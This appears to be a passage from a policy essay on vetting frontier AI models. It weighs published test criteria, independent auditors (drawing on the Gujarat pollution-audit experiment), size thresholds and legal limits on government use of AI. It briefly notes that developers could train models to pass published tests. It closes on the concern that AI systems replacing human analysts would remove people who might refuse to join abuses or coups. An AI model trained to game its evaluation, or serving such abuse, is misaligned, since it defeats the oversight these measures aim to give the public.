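Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to detect. If two models had the same test results and one waited a week for approval while the other waited two months, the second developer could demand an explanation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is a modest precedent, since it keeps its cases confidential but works to legal deadlines and publishes yearly totals. Hardly any evidence comes from AI itself. Publishing the criteria would also let companies train a model to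 pass the test, and the largest companies would try to influence which test the government chose.

The evidence on independent auditors is better, and it counts against the accord. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as clean, and the factories then polluted less.

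The six companies in the accord will hire their own auditors, much as the Gujarati factories did. The non-profit METR receives computing credits from developers whose models it tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Tech Policy Press also doubts that the government's own testers are independent of the industry. It would be easy to set up a central fund, with contributions from all developers, to pay auditors. Checking the results would be harder than in Gujarat, because no instrument measures a model's danger as reliably as a meter measures smoke.

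Lighter duties for small developers reduce their compliance costs. A federal draft from June would cover only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the original FRONTIER Act also set duties by size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Such thresholds can distort growth. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, an unusual number of companies have 49. But a frontier developer would gain little by keeping its revenue below $50 million, since one training run costs more than that. More seriously, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could build a dangerous model and remain exempt, so a threshold should also take account of the model's capability.

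Limits on government use would protect citizens whichever developer the state buys from. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. A law would be harder to change, although the American government has a mixed record of obeying such laws. In 1978 Congress required intelligence agencies to get approval from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some wiretaps without that approval, and the public found out only when newspapers reported it in 2005. The court approved more than 99 per cent of the applications it received up to 2012, though its judges often required changes first.

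Both Bush's programme and the later mass collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, became public because people inside the government objected and talked to journalists. If AI systems took over the work of analysts, they would replace some of the people who might object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have a similar fear about coups, which would be easier to carry out if AI systems replaced people who might refuse to take part. A law on government use of AI could partly make up for this loss by requiring agencies to record what they ask AI systems to do and to show those records to outside inspectors.
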